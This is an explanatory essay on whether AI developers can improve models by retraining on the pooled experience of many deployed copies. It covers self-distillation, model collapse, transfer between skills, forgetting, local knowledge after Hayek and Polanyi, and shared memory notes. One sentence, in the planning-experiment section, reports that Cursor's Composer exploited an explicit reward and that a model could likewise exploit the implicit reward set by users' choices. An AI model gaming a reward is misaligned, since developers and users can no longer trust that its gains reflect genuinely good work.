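The value of each kind of data also depends on how much there is of the others. When the models had practised in only a few environments, adding more tasks helped very little. In one comparison, two training runs used the same number of tokens and amount of computation but divided them differently among environments, tasks and attempts. Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

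For a bookkeeping fleet, a new firm is probably most like a new world, since it has its own accounts, software and habits. A second copy at the same firm mostly supplies new content in a world the model has already seen. A thousand copies at a thousand firms should therefore teach the model far more than a thousand copies at ten firms. This extrapolates from training environments to workplaces. He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not their exact values. That order, with environments first, tasks second and repeated attempts last, held in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of work they tested.

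Variety also helped in other experiments. *RLVE* (2025) describes training four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, each with problems that a program could check. All four did better on 50 unfamiliar environments as the number of training environments grew. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that agents got better at using software tools as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase produced a smaller gain, but it added only 10 environments instead of 25, so this is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

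The clearest test outside software comes from robots. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers recorded people pouring water and positioning a computer mouse in 32 places, with 120 demonstrations in each. They trained robots on various portions of these recordings and tested them in eight new places. Performance rose roughly as a power law with the number of training places. Extra demonstrations in each place helped at first, but using all of them was hardly better than using half.

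The researchers then chose 32 places, with a different object in each, and collected 50 demonstrations per place for each of two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected all the demonstrations in one afternoon, and the trained robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. A commercial fleet might record far more than 1,600 demonstrations per task in a day. But the researchers could choose their places for variety, while a commercial fleet goes wherever customers pay for it. If most of a bookkeeping fleet's customers are small building firms with the same accounting software, a copy at the thousandth firm may add little more than a second copy at the first firm would.

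## Do the skills learned from pooled experience carry over and last?

The model itself wrote much of the text that a fleet collects, however many workplaces the fleet covers. Training on that text could teach the model nothing or reinforce its mistakes. If the model does learn something useful, the lesson is worth much less if it helps only with the tasks the copies practised, or if later updates erase it.

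### Can a model learn from its own copies' work?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that language models can keep building knowledge as people do. In an online discussion, a critic replied that humanity has progressed for thousands of years without anyone learning continually for that long, because each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start. The critic argued that a developer could do the same through fleet learning, by letting a million copies gather a week of experience each and using it to train the next version a month later.

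Byrnes replied that it makes little difference whether the developer trains a new model or continues training the old one, because experience alone isn't enough. He argued that training a model on everything it wrote would not make it smarter. Training it only on the conclusions it reached after thinking a problem through might work a little, but some conclusions would be wrong, and training would lock them in. The model would then build further mistakes on top of them, and Byrnes expected it to get dumber in the long run. He didn't think this process could match human mathematicians, who invented their subject from scratch without software to check their proofs.

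The reply was that checked results differ from raw output. Copies doing real work could run experiments and have people review their work, and the developer would train on the results that passed these checks. Training on the raw transcripts would be like teaching a schoolchild from the lab notebooks of a million graduate students instead of the textbooks that eventually come out of them.

Another commenter worked out what raw output does. Suppose the model gives output *x* the probability *p*(*x*), and the retrained version gives it *q*(*x*). With a very large sample of the model's own output, training minimises

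−(sum over outputs *x* of *p*(*x*) × log *q*(*x*)),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The model is already the best possible predictor of its own behaviour, so training leaves it where it was. If it books deposits as a liability 90% of the time and as revenue 10% of the time, 1,000 logs will contain about 900 liabilities and 100 revenues, and a model trained on them will again choose liability 90% of the time.

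Byrnes agreed that this holds at ordinary settings, but not if the developer changes the temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1, nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5, the model's 90% preference for liability becomes 98.8% after one round of sampling and retraining, and 99.98% after two. At *T* = 2, it falls to 75% and then 63%. Low temperatures make the model more likely to repeat its most common answer, and high ones make its answers more random, but neither adds information about how the deposit should be classified.

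Selecting which logs to train on adds information. At the building firm, the correct answer is revenue. If the bookkeeper there rejects every wrong entry, about 100 of the 1,000 logs remain, all with revenue as the answer, and a model trained on them will choose revenue every time. Although the model wrote all of this training data, the bookkeeper's rejections added the information about which answer is correct. Real logs also contain invoices, error messages and users' replies, none of which the model wrote, so even without selection they contain more new information than the logs in the mathematical case.

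One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-weight model answer about 10,000 programming problems once each, with the temperature changed and the least likely tokens cut off. They then trained the model on its answers without checking whether the answers were right. Its success rate on a separate set of problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Training on such samples makes a model more precise where only one token will do, while keeping several options open where several would work. But by their formula, training on answers sampled at a temperature of 1 with nothing cut off only keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

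Zhang and colleagues also tried a temperature so high that about 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and the model still improved, to 48.1%. It is very unlikely to have learned programming from such answers, so the training presumably brought out ability it already had. That improvement is useful, but a developer can get it without a fleet.

A model can also do some of the selecting. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had a model with 4 billion weights write eight solutions to each of thousands of questions. The same model checked each solution in several ways, for example by inferring the question from the solution. They kept only the solutions that passed every check five times. Training on these raised the model's scores by 3.9 and 4.4 points on two sets of programming problems, and by 10 and 6.7 points on two maths competitions. Training on unchecked programming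 solutions made the model worse.

This works when a model recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one, which is often the case in maths and programming. It wouldn't help at the building firm, where the model would approve the wrong booking for the same reason it made the booking.

The quality of the test used to select training examples can matter more than the number of examples. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes models that wrote programs and trained on those that passed a test. With a strict test, the gains built up from round to round. Models trained with the strict test also did better than models trained with a more lenient test and four times the budget for collecting examples. For a fleet, this suggests that a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded may help more than additional copies.

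### Five generations of planners

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the critic's proposal. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 planning puzzles of each of three kinds. A program checked every plan, and they discarded failed attempts. If several versions of the model solved the same puzzle, they kept only the shortest plan. They trained the next version on all the plans kept so far, and repeated this for five generations. The table shows how many of the 1,000 puzzles of each kind the model solved, averaged over three runs.

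| Puzzle | Original model | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks in a given order) | 52 | 154 |
| Rovers (plan the work of robots on Mars) | 41 | 206 |
| Sokoban (push boxes around a maze) | 33 | 97 |

Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. When Corrêa and colleagues also trained the models on failed attempts, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld puzzles, despite training on 4,017 attempts instead of 356. They attribute the small gain to a better understanding of the puzzle format and instructions.

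Byrnes and the critic both assumed the developer should train on the final result without the reasoning behind it. Here the training data included the reasoning, and the model improved anyway. Some of that reasoning must have been poor, but none of it had led to a failed plan.

The experiment tested the model on the same puzzles it had practiced on, so some of the gain could come from remembering solutions. Memory can't explain all of it, though, because by the fifth generation the training data contained solutions to 356 Blocksworld puzzles and the model still solved only 154 in one attempt. Progress slowed after the third generation, and even the best version failed at almost four puzzles in five. The most important limit is the feedback, since a program can check a plan perfectly, but an accountant who leaves an entry unchanged may not have looked at it.

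Corrêa and colleagues also proved that training only on successes is a special case of RL, with a reward of 1 for an attempt someone keeps and 0 for one they discard. Users therefore set a reward whenever their choices determine the next training set, even if nobody designed it, and a model could learn to exploit that reward as Cursor's Composer exploited an explicit one. Users have probably been setting such rewards for years, because they post the chatbot answers they like on the web, where developers collect text to train the next model.

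### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. Sampling alone can cause it. If a certain kind of invoice comes up in one session in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learned only from that sample would stop producing it, and no later generation could recover it. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work in which collapse removes the rarest parts of what a model learns instead of weakening everything evenly. It also cites work in which code models deteriorated after repeated training on their own output. Encountering rare cases is a main reason for having a large fleet, so losing them would be particularly harmful.

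Collapse can be avoided, however. According to research cited in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), it depends on how developers generate the data and how much human data they keep. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two further remedies from earlier studies: keeping the old data when adding each new generation's data, and mixing in real data.

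In their own work, they tested what happens when an imperfect judge filters the output. They trained a small image model on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The digits degenerated without a filter, but with one they became sharper and eventually looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

The long-run result is less encouraging. For a simple statistical model, Yi and colleagues divided the error after one round of retraining into

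error = noise from limited sampling + error that remains after filtering.

The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. More examples don't remove the other part, which depends on the judge's bias and how good the model was to begin with. Over many rounds, the model converges on the judge's beliefs. If the judge is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A million copies can therefore remove almost all the noise, but if most bookkeepers wrongly think deposits are revenue, the model will end up making the same mistake.

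This supports part of Byrnes's argument. A model that judges its own work may gain from one round of training, as Lee and Liang's did, but on this analysis many rounds would lead it to settle on its own beliefs, including the false ones. The spiral of errors Byrnes describes is much less likely where audits, tests or customers can prove the model wrong. Corrêa and colleagues ran their experiment for up to ten generations, with an exact check, and saw no sign of collapse. Research at the edge of human knowledge, where nobody can yet tell whether an answer is right, remains difficult for fleet learning, as it does for people.

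### Do practised skills help with unpractised tasks?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at what they get to practise and not much else. He disputes the idea that AI systems shut away in a data centre could improve one another until they surpassed people at everything. He points out that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law. Companies also build practice environments one at a time. According to Mechanize, a company that sells them, a single engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects one observed weakness. Reed suggests that this piecemeal work wouldn't be necessary if practice generalised well.

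He then argues that for most jobs the material for practice doesn't exist. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or raise money, but hardly any record of the steps people took and what resulted. Training on such writing is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself.

Reed thinks simulation can't fill the gap either, because an AI developer that has never run a restaurant can't reliably tell whether its simulated restaurants are realistic. Some of the information doesn't even exist before deployment, since customers reveal what they want only when somebody offers them something. Reed concludes that models will have to learn most jobs by being deployed in them. He adds that more sample-efficient models wouldn't change this, since without deployment they would have nothing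 to learn from.

If he is right, fleets are the only large source of practice for most work, but each fleet learns only the jobs that people give it. He admits that this is partly guesswork and that RL may generalise better than he thinks. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it does, at least for some skills.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts of one kind and tested it on other kinds. For maths, a program checked the final answer. For conversation, a separate model trained on human preferences scored the whole reply. They also trained versions to imitate 5,000 written solutions or conversations from other sources. The table shows scores in per cent. The conversation score is the model's adjusted win rate against a reference model, judged by another AI.

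| Training | Maths | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| RL on maths | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL on conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Imitation of maths solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Imitation of conversations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

RL on maths raised the programming score by 24.4 points, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. RL on conversation improved maths nearly as much as RL on maths did. Transfer to conversation was limited, and even training on 46 times as many questions from many subjects brought the conversation score to just 30.3 when a program or model checked only the final answers. Good conversation depends on what people like, which a right-or-wrong check doesn't measure.

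The gains in maths and programming may reflect ability the model already had. Yin and colleagues started from a model that had learned only to predict text, and most of the improvement in both subjects came within the first 1,000 prompts. That seems too few to teach a model to program, but enough to teach it to reason carefully before answering. Scores on graduate-level science questions, which also require a lot of knowledge, stayed at 43.4% after RL on maths.

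Other experiments show a similar but uneven pattern:

- *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that RL on games improved a model with 3 billion weights by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles, although it remained poor at the games themselves.
- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that maths training helped in every other field tested, while training on database queries did slight harm to maths. The comparison uses theoretical bounds on accuracy, not measured scores.
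- *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites earlier work in which RL on maths carried over to many fields, while imitation of maths solutions carried over much less.
- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. On a standard maths test, its score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after RL. But the original model had failed largely because it didn't put its answers in the required form, so much of the first jump came from learning the format.

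Reed's claim that RL generalises poorly is therefore too strong for reasoning problems with checkable answers. His main examples, though, are jobs such as managing a company, where success depends on what other people know and want. None of these experiments tests anything like that, and most used small models and short, self-contained questions. The weak transfer from maths to conversation fits his argument. Bookkeeping could plausibly make a fleet better at checking stock records, which takes the same care with figures, but the fleet would have to write reports for finance directors to learn what they want to read.

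### Do old skills survive repeated updates?

The next update may also erase a lesson, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate 5,000 conversations lowered its maths score by 25.4 points. Training it to imitate maths solutions lowered its score on four-choice science questions from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. This means not all of the drop was lost knowledge, though a customer would still get worse results.

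Fleet learning makes forgetting more serious because it involves so many updates. If every weekly release lost 1% of some old ability, 41% would be gone after a year. Composer's five-hour cycle would mean about 1,750 updates a year, and a loss of 0.01% each time, too small for any test to detect, would add up to 16%. Real losses may not accumulate so steadily, but a developer should still compare each version with much older ones as well as with the last.

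How much a model forgets depends on how the developer trains it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both RL and imitation. When the two methods reached the same level on the new task, the models trained by RL kept their old skills almost intact, while those trained by imitation lost a good deal. In maths, even small gains from imitation came with sharp losses on other tasks.

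Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the loss from how much training had changed the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the divergence that distillation also uses, taking the old version's probabilities as *p* and the new version's as *q*. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B. The old model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. RL reinforces both good answers in proportion, so the new model might give A 74.25% of the time, B 24.75% and a wrong answer 1%, a divergence of about 0.43. If the developer instead has the model imitate examples that all use B, it might give A 1% of the time, B 98% and a wrong answer 1%, a divergence of about 2.74. Both new versions are right 99% of the time, but the second one's divergence from the old model is more than six times as large.

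In a small test with images, this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71%. Imitation caused even less forgetting than RL when the examples were chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its old behaviour. Forgetting therefore depends mainly on which answers the model trains on, and RL has an advantage because it uses the model's own. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that training on a model's own output reduces forgetting.

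However, training that shifts a model less can also be slower. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model of the same size forgot less when trained through RL than through imitation, but it learned to answer science questions more slowly. When the model almost never gives the right answer, the developer has to train it to imitate users' corrections instead, which moves it further from its old behaviour. The unusual lessons a fleet might be most useful for collecting are therefore the most likely to disrupt what the model already knows.

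Another remedy, called replay, mixes old training material with the new. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose replay data combined examples from its predecessor's original training data with new ones that the predecessor generated. Unselected output from the old model can't teach that model anything new, but it helps keep the new version close to the old one. Replay takes extra computation, with each new lesson needing about twice as much training if half of every batch is old material. It also protects only the skills that the developer thinks to include. A rare fraud that the fleet learned about in March may not appear in the logs again for months, so the developer has to save those examples and keep using them.

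Merging the old and new weights would take less compute, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that it didn't prevent forgetting, even when only two models were merged.

A developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it on everything collected since. Corrêa and colleagues did this in their planning experiment, where every generation started from the original Qwen model. Damage to the weights then can't build up from one update to the next, although mistakes in the stored examples still can. The cost grows with every release. If each week brings one batch of data, the release in week *n* has to train on *n* batches, and after *n* weeks the developer has processed

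1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2

batches in total. Over a year of weekly releases, that comes to 1,378 batches instead of 52, or more than 26 times as much training. Keeping only the best example for each task, as Corrêa and colleagues did, reduces the cost considerably when the same tasks keep coming back. A developer could also update the current version every week and return to the earlier checkpoint only a few times a year, at the risk of some forgetting in between.

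## What local knowledge does pooled retraining miss?

A developer can preserve a lesson through hundreds of updates only if it reaches the shared weights, and much of what the accountant learned at the building firm might never get there. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, thinks this is true of most productive knowledge. In a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced by the blogger DBx (2026), the company wrote that central planning fails because such knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that collecting knowledge for a centralised intelligence faces the same problem. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is concentrating on customisation, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The four qualities it lists are separate obstacles, and a developer can overcome some much more easily than others.

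### Hayek on local knowledge, Polanyi on tacit knowledge

The company cited Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek contrasted scientific knowledge of general rules with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing that a machine is not fully employed, that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. He thought a board of experts might well have the best scientific knowledge but could not use this local knowledge. Many people hold it in small and often contradictory pieces, it changes daily, and it is lost in statistics that lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions and learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world from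 prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example, a manufacturer only has to see that its price has risen.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that, unlike Hayek's examples, is hard to put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist can keep his balance without being able to explain how, or while believing a completely wrong explanation. Recognition is similar. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to practise at the bedside to identify the disease, and most descriptions of a friend's face would fit millions of other people. Polanyi didn't claim that the details are impossible to discover. Studies of movement can identify some of what a cyclist does, but a list of movements doesn't teach anyone to coordinate them. A teacher's instructions always leave out something that the pupil has to learn by his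 own effort.

This gap is a smaller problem for a neural network, which can learn from examples instead of instructions. If enough people label photographs of faces, a network can learn to recognise the faces although nobody has explained how. Tacit knowledge can therefore be pooled, as long as somebody records examples of it, and it is a different matter whether the knowledge holds in more than one place:

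| | Holds almost everywhere | Holds in one place |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to state | An invoice needs a date | This client's accounts are due on the 12th |
| Hard to state | How to balance a bicycle | How much detail this finance director will read |

Goldfarb notes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters can have a great deal of tacit know-how about marketing and supply chains, while many decisions at a local branch follow a written manual. People often assume the opposite, that local knowledge is tacit and central knowledge is explicit.

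The sociologist Harry Collins argued, as Knowledge Problem (2010) summarises his view, that balancing on a bicycle takes bodily knowledge, but riding in traffic takes collective knowledge, which belongs to a community and changes with it, as a language does. Collins also argued that computers would never drive cars through traffic to a destination, a prediction that Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, sets against the arrival of self-driving cars. The cars are good evidence that a machine can acquire at least some collective knowledge from recorded examples. But a flash of the headlights may mean "go first" in one city and "stay put" in another, so a car that had learned one city's custom well would still misread the signal in the other.

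### Four ways for a lesson to stay out

Pooled retraining misses some local knowledge simply because nobody recorded it. Suppose a delivery driver at the front desk tells the accountant that his company's second invoice is only a reminder. An AI copy that works with the firm's email and ledger never hears this. Reed points out that most jobs leave no record of the steps people took, and one remedy he mentions is to hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors while they do their jobs. That would be expensive, and although it would capture the driver's remark, it might not capture how the accountant interpreted it.

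A log can also record what a copy did without showing whether it was the right choice. Suppose a copy writes to a customer about an overdue bill, and the customer pays three weeks later. The log contains the letter and the payment, but it doesn't show whether a firmer letter would have brought the money sooner or lost the customer. Patel makes this point in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* about running a business, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected. The outcome takes months or years, and nobody can replay the same situation a thousand times with small changes to see which action made the difference. Pooling letters from a thousand firms could show which tone works best on average, but that tone may be wrong for a customer who has bought from the same firm for 20 years.

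Other lessons are recorded with the right answer, but they apply at only one site, so they are too rare in the pool for the model to learn. When the bookkeeper deletes the duplicate invoice from the supplier that sends everything twice, she provides a good training example. But copies of the model at other firms never deal with this supplier, so every example has to come from her firm. If the supplier invoices once a week and the model needs 1,000 examples, collecting them will take 19 years. Patel observes that products that learn from live use, such as Cursor's Tab, have so far had to learn the same thing across a great many users. He has not seen one learn different things for different users, because a single session contains enough for a person to learn from but too little to train a model.

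Finally, the lesson may contradict what is true elsewhere, or may no longer be true. If the supplier replaces its software in June and starts sending each invoice only once, a model that learned from the spring's logs might discard a second, genuine invoice for the same amount. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because of change, and that national statistics look so stable that economists underestimated how much managers have to adjust from day to day. A pooled training set can hide change in the same way, because a thousand firms' habits may look steady on average while each firm keeps changing its own.

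### When firms follow opposite rules

Contradiction is the one obstacle that more data can't reduce at all. Suppose 60% of firms book customers' deposits as a liability and 40% book them as revenue, and that each firm is right by its own rules. If a model can't tell which firm it is serving and chooses liability with probability *a*, its chance of being right is

0.6 × *a* + 0.4 × (1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.2 × *a*.

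This is highest when *a* is 1, so the model's best possible accuracy is 60%, which it reaches by always choosing liability. If the developer instead trains it to imitate the firms' correct entries, it will choose liability 60% of the time, as the firms do, and be right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Adding another million firms with the same split would not change either figure.

A model that can read the firm's rule can be right every time, and it needs very little information to do so. By the formula for a pass-or-fail verdict, an answer with odds of 60 to 40 contains 0.97 bits. The rule doesn't even have to be written down. Suppose the copy can look up earlier deposits in the ledger and that 90% of them follow the firm's rule. Copying the latest entry makes the model right 90% of the time, and going with the majority of three makes it right 97% of the time, if the mistakes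 are independent of each other. (They won't be if an earlier copy made all three entries by guessing.)

Pooled experience shows which questions have a local answer. An accountant who has worked at only one firm may not know that anyone books deposits differently. The developer can see from a thousand ledgers that firms disagree about deposits, while 99% of them book rent the same way. Suppose a question takes one minute of the bookkeeper's time and a wrong entry takes five minutes to correct. Guessing would lead to an average of two minutes of corrections for a deposit but only three seconds for rent, so the copy should ask only about the deposit. The copy can also learn from the pool where firms usually keep such rules, what an outdated policy document looks like, and how to word the question. These skills would carry over to a firm that contributed nothing to the pool. The training records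 must include each firm's rule or its earlier entries alongside the right answer, or the model will learn only to guess.

Hayek came close to this distinction in a 1952 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3803* (2022). He described a merchant's knowledge as knowledge of particular circumstances or, perhaps, "a technique of ascertaining those circumstances in a given field", and thought nobody could acquire it once and for all. That is true of the circumstances, but a technique for finding them can stay useful for years, and a fleet could learn much of it.

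Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI undermines Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot". In their model, a shop is worth nothing to headquarters without the manager's knowledge of local tastes. If that knowledge can't be transferred, the business does better when the manager controls the shop. If AI can extract it, headquarters can do better by coordinating all the shops, provided the gains from coordination are large enough. The model assumes that AI can extract the knowledge, and the paper's evidence for this consists of examples. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. Starting in 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite,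 and it later generated separate restocking orders for each store.

Both systems show a centre using local facts, but they worked by continually reading data from each store. If Mrs. Fields had trained a model on every store's past sales and then cut it off from live data, the model could have learned that rain reduces sales, but not that it was raining in Denver. The examples therefore support giving copies access to local facts more than storing those facts in shared weights. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that people may keep an advantage in handling rare cases, reading faces and voices, and judging highly individual preferences, although they expect the advantage to shrink.

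### One laboratory's slides

Patel illustrates the same distinction with a story about a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist expected AI to take a long time to do her job. She had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem for deep learning and that they "could easily train for that". Patel didn't dispute this, but he objected that it isn't worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for that laboratory's next small task. He argued that people are valuable because they learn such things from a few words of correction.

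Identifying specimens by their appearance, as the biologist does, was one of Polanyi's main examples of tacit knowledge. Even if she can't say how she recognises a macrophage, she can label one. At five seconds a dot, 2,000 labels would take her less than three hours. The engineer would need longer to collect the images, train the classifier and test it. If that takes two working days and the classifier saves the biologist ten minutes a day, it would take a little over five months to recover the time they both spent, assuming that an hour of her time is worth the same as an hour of the engineer's. By then, the laboratory may have changed its stain. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that Patel is right about small tasks in a single laboratory, even though the AI researcher is right that the task is easy to train for.

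Neither considered pooling slides from a thousand laboratories. One training set would then include differences in stains, thickness and microscopes, much as researchers recorded people pouring water in 32 places for robots to learn from. A model trained this way might recognise macrophages on a new laboratory's slides without further training, which would mean the skill was less local than it seemed. It would still fail if dots that looked the same were macrophages on one laboratory's slides and debris on another's. This would be the same problem as with the deposits, and the model would need a few labelled slides from the laboratory to tell whether the dots there were macrophages or debris.

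Patel claims more broadly that a job consists of a hundred such judgements a day, which differ from person to person and from day to day. Pooling could handle the ones that many laboratories share, but he doesn't estimate how many are shared.

### How much of work is local?

Hayek reminded his readers that they had spent much of their working lives learning particular jobs after finishing their theoretical training. Patel similarly thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to a company, such as knowing how the organisation fits together, how to work with its systems and staff, and what usually goes wrong there. He says none of this can be "stuffed into a shared training run". He also repeats the common remark that employees aren't productive on balance until they have been in a job for six months or more. None of these claims is a measurement, and the six months also include learning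 that isn't specific to the employer, such as a graduate's first experience of preparing accounts against a deadline.

Labour economists distinguish general skills, which are useful to many employers, from firm-specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. They usually have to infer the amount of firm-specific skill from pay. Suppose two bookkeepers each have ten years of experience, but one spent all ten at her present firm and the other has just arrived. If the first earns 10% more, the difference might reflect the value of what she knows about the firm. It might also reflect a pay scale that rewards long service, or people's tendency to stay in jobs that suit them. Economists have argued for decades over how to separate these explanations. The difference may also understate the value of her knowledge, because a firm has little reason to pay in full for knowledge that no other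 employer wants.

The typical American employee has been with the same employer for about four years, and firms evidently survive the turnover, so most people must be able to learn enough about a new workplace within a few years at most. But tenure figures don't show what a firm loses each time somebody leaves, or how much the newcomer learns from colleagues who stayed.

The decline of independent shops is weak evidence that local knowledge matters less than Hayek thought, at least in retail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. If local knowledge were decisive, these businesses should have kept their share. The evidence is weak because large chains also buy more cheaply and still employ local managers who know the area.

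The most direct way to measure the value of an organisation's knowledge is to give the same AI model the same work with and without it. Google's A/B test of a Gemini model trained on the company's engineering records comes close. The customised model did clearly better, even though ordinary Gemini could already read the code in front of it. But the records also contain many general lessons about repairing software, so not all of the gain came from knowledge specific to Google. The result shows that an organisation's experience is worth having. But the building firm will never have nearly as many records as Google, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn a small firm's habits in the same way.

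Another indication comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Reed reports that the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of those solutions probably break a project's own conventions, which no general test would check, while others may be bad code. Without the reasons for each rejection, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from missing local knowledge.

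Another weakness of all these measures is that they show how much local knowledge is worth, or how long people take to acquire it, but not how hard it would be for a copy to find. Patel himself expects that an AI system with human-like abilities could read all of a company's messages and shared files in minutes. A new accountant may need weeks to learn every client's deadline, while a copy with access to the calendar can look them up in seconds. The finance director's taste in reports isn't in the calendar, so the copy may have to send him as many reports as the accountant did to learn what he will read.

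## Can notes, memory or separate weights for each customer fill the gap?

A copy that can look up the building firm's habits doesn't need them in its weights. The developer could therefore train the shared weights on what is true at most firms and store what is true at only one firm in a cheaper form, such as text that the copy reads during a session or extra weights that only one customer uses.

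### How a lesson becomes a note

The simplest form of memory is to put the full record of earlier sessions into the model's input, so the model can learn from it in context. This stops working once the record is too long to fit, and even before then the model has to reread all of it in every session. Most memory systems therefore reduce the record to short lessons.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a memory system from the authors' own firm, the Memory Company. When a task ends, the agent receives feedback and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It stores the rule with a title and the question a future copy would probably ask. A filter rejects harmful or worthless entries. If the new rule only restates an old one, the system adds it there as further evidence. The next copy searches the store before it acts and later reports whether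 the rules it found were useful, which affects their rank in later searches.

At the building firm, the question might be "Does this supplier send duplicates?" and the rule "When a second invoice has the same number as the first, delete it." One correction from the bookkeeper is enough to produce this entry, which every copy connected to the store can then use. A shared store therefore pools experience without training, and it suits lessons too rare for retraining to pick up.

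Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It attempted each task four times, and a program checked almost all the results. The model's weights never changed. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

| Model | No memory | Memory, told only "right" or "wrong" | Memory, shown the right actions after a failure |
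|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with only pass-or-fail feedback. But after solving a task, the model solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with pass-or-fail feedback, compared with 65% with corrections, perhaps because without corrections it had found the solution itself.

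The notes also helped a different model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Sonnet's notes, which was better than with its own, and Sonnet succeeded 31.4% of the time with Mistral's. An adapter wouldn't transfer like this, since it fits only the model it was trained on. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects customers to become locked in to one provider, because switching would be like firing an employee with months of experience. But if that experience is stored as text that the customer controls, the customer can take much of it to a new provider.

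These results come from a company testing its own product, with one run per condition and feedback that was never wrong or late. The agent also met the same 97 tasks each time, although the simulated customers varied what they said. On first attempts, it did about as well as an agent without memory, even though its store already contained lessons from earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones. The notes helped when a situation came back, but did little for new ones. That is acceptable in a store of local rules, but it means notes of this kind can't replace the general skill in the shared weights.

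### How much should a copy remember?

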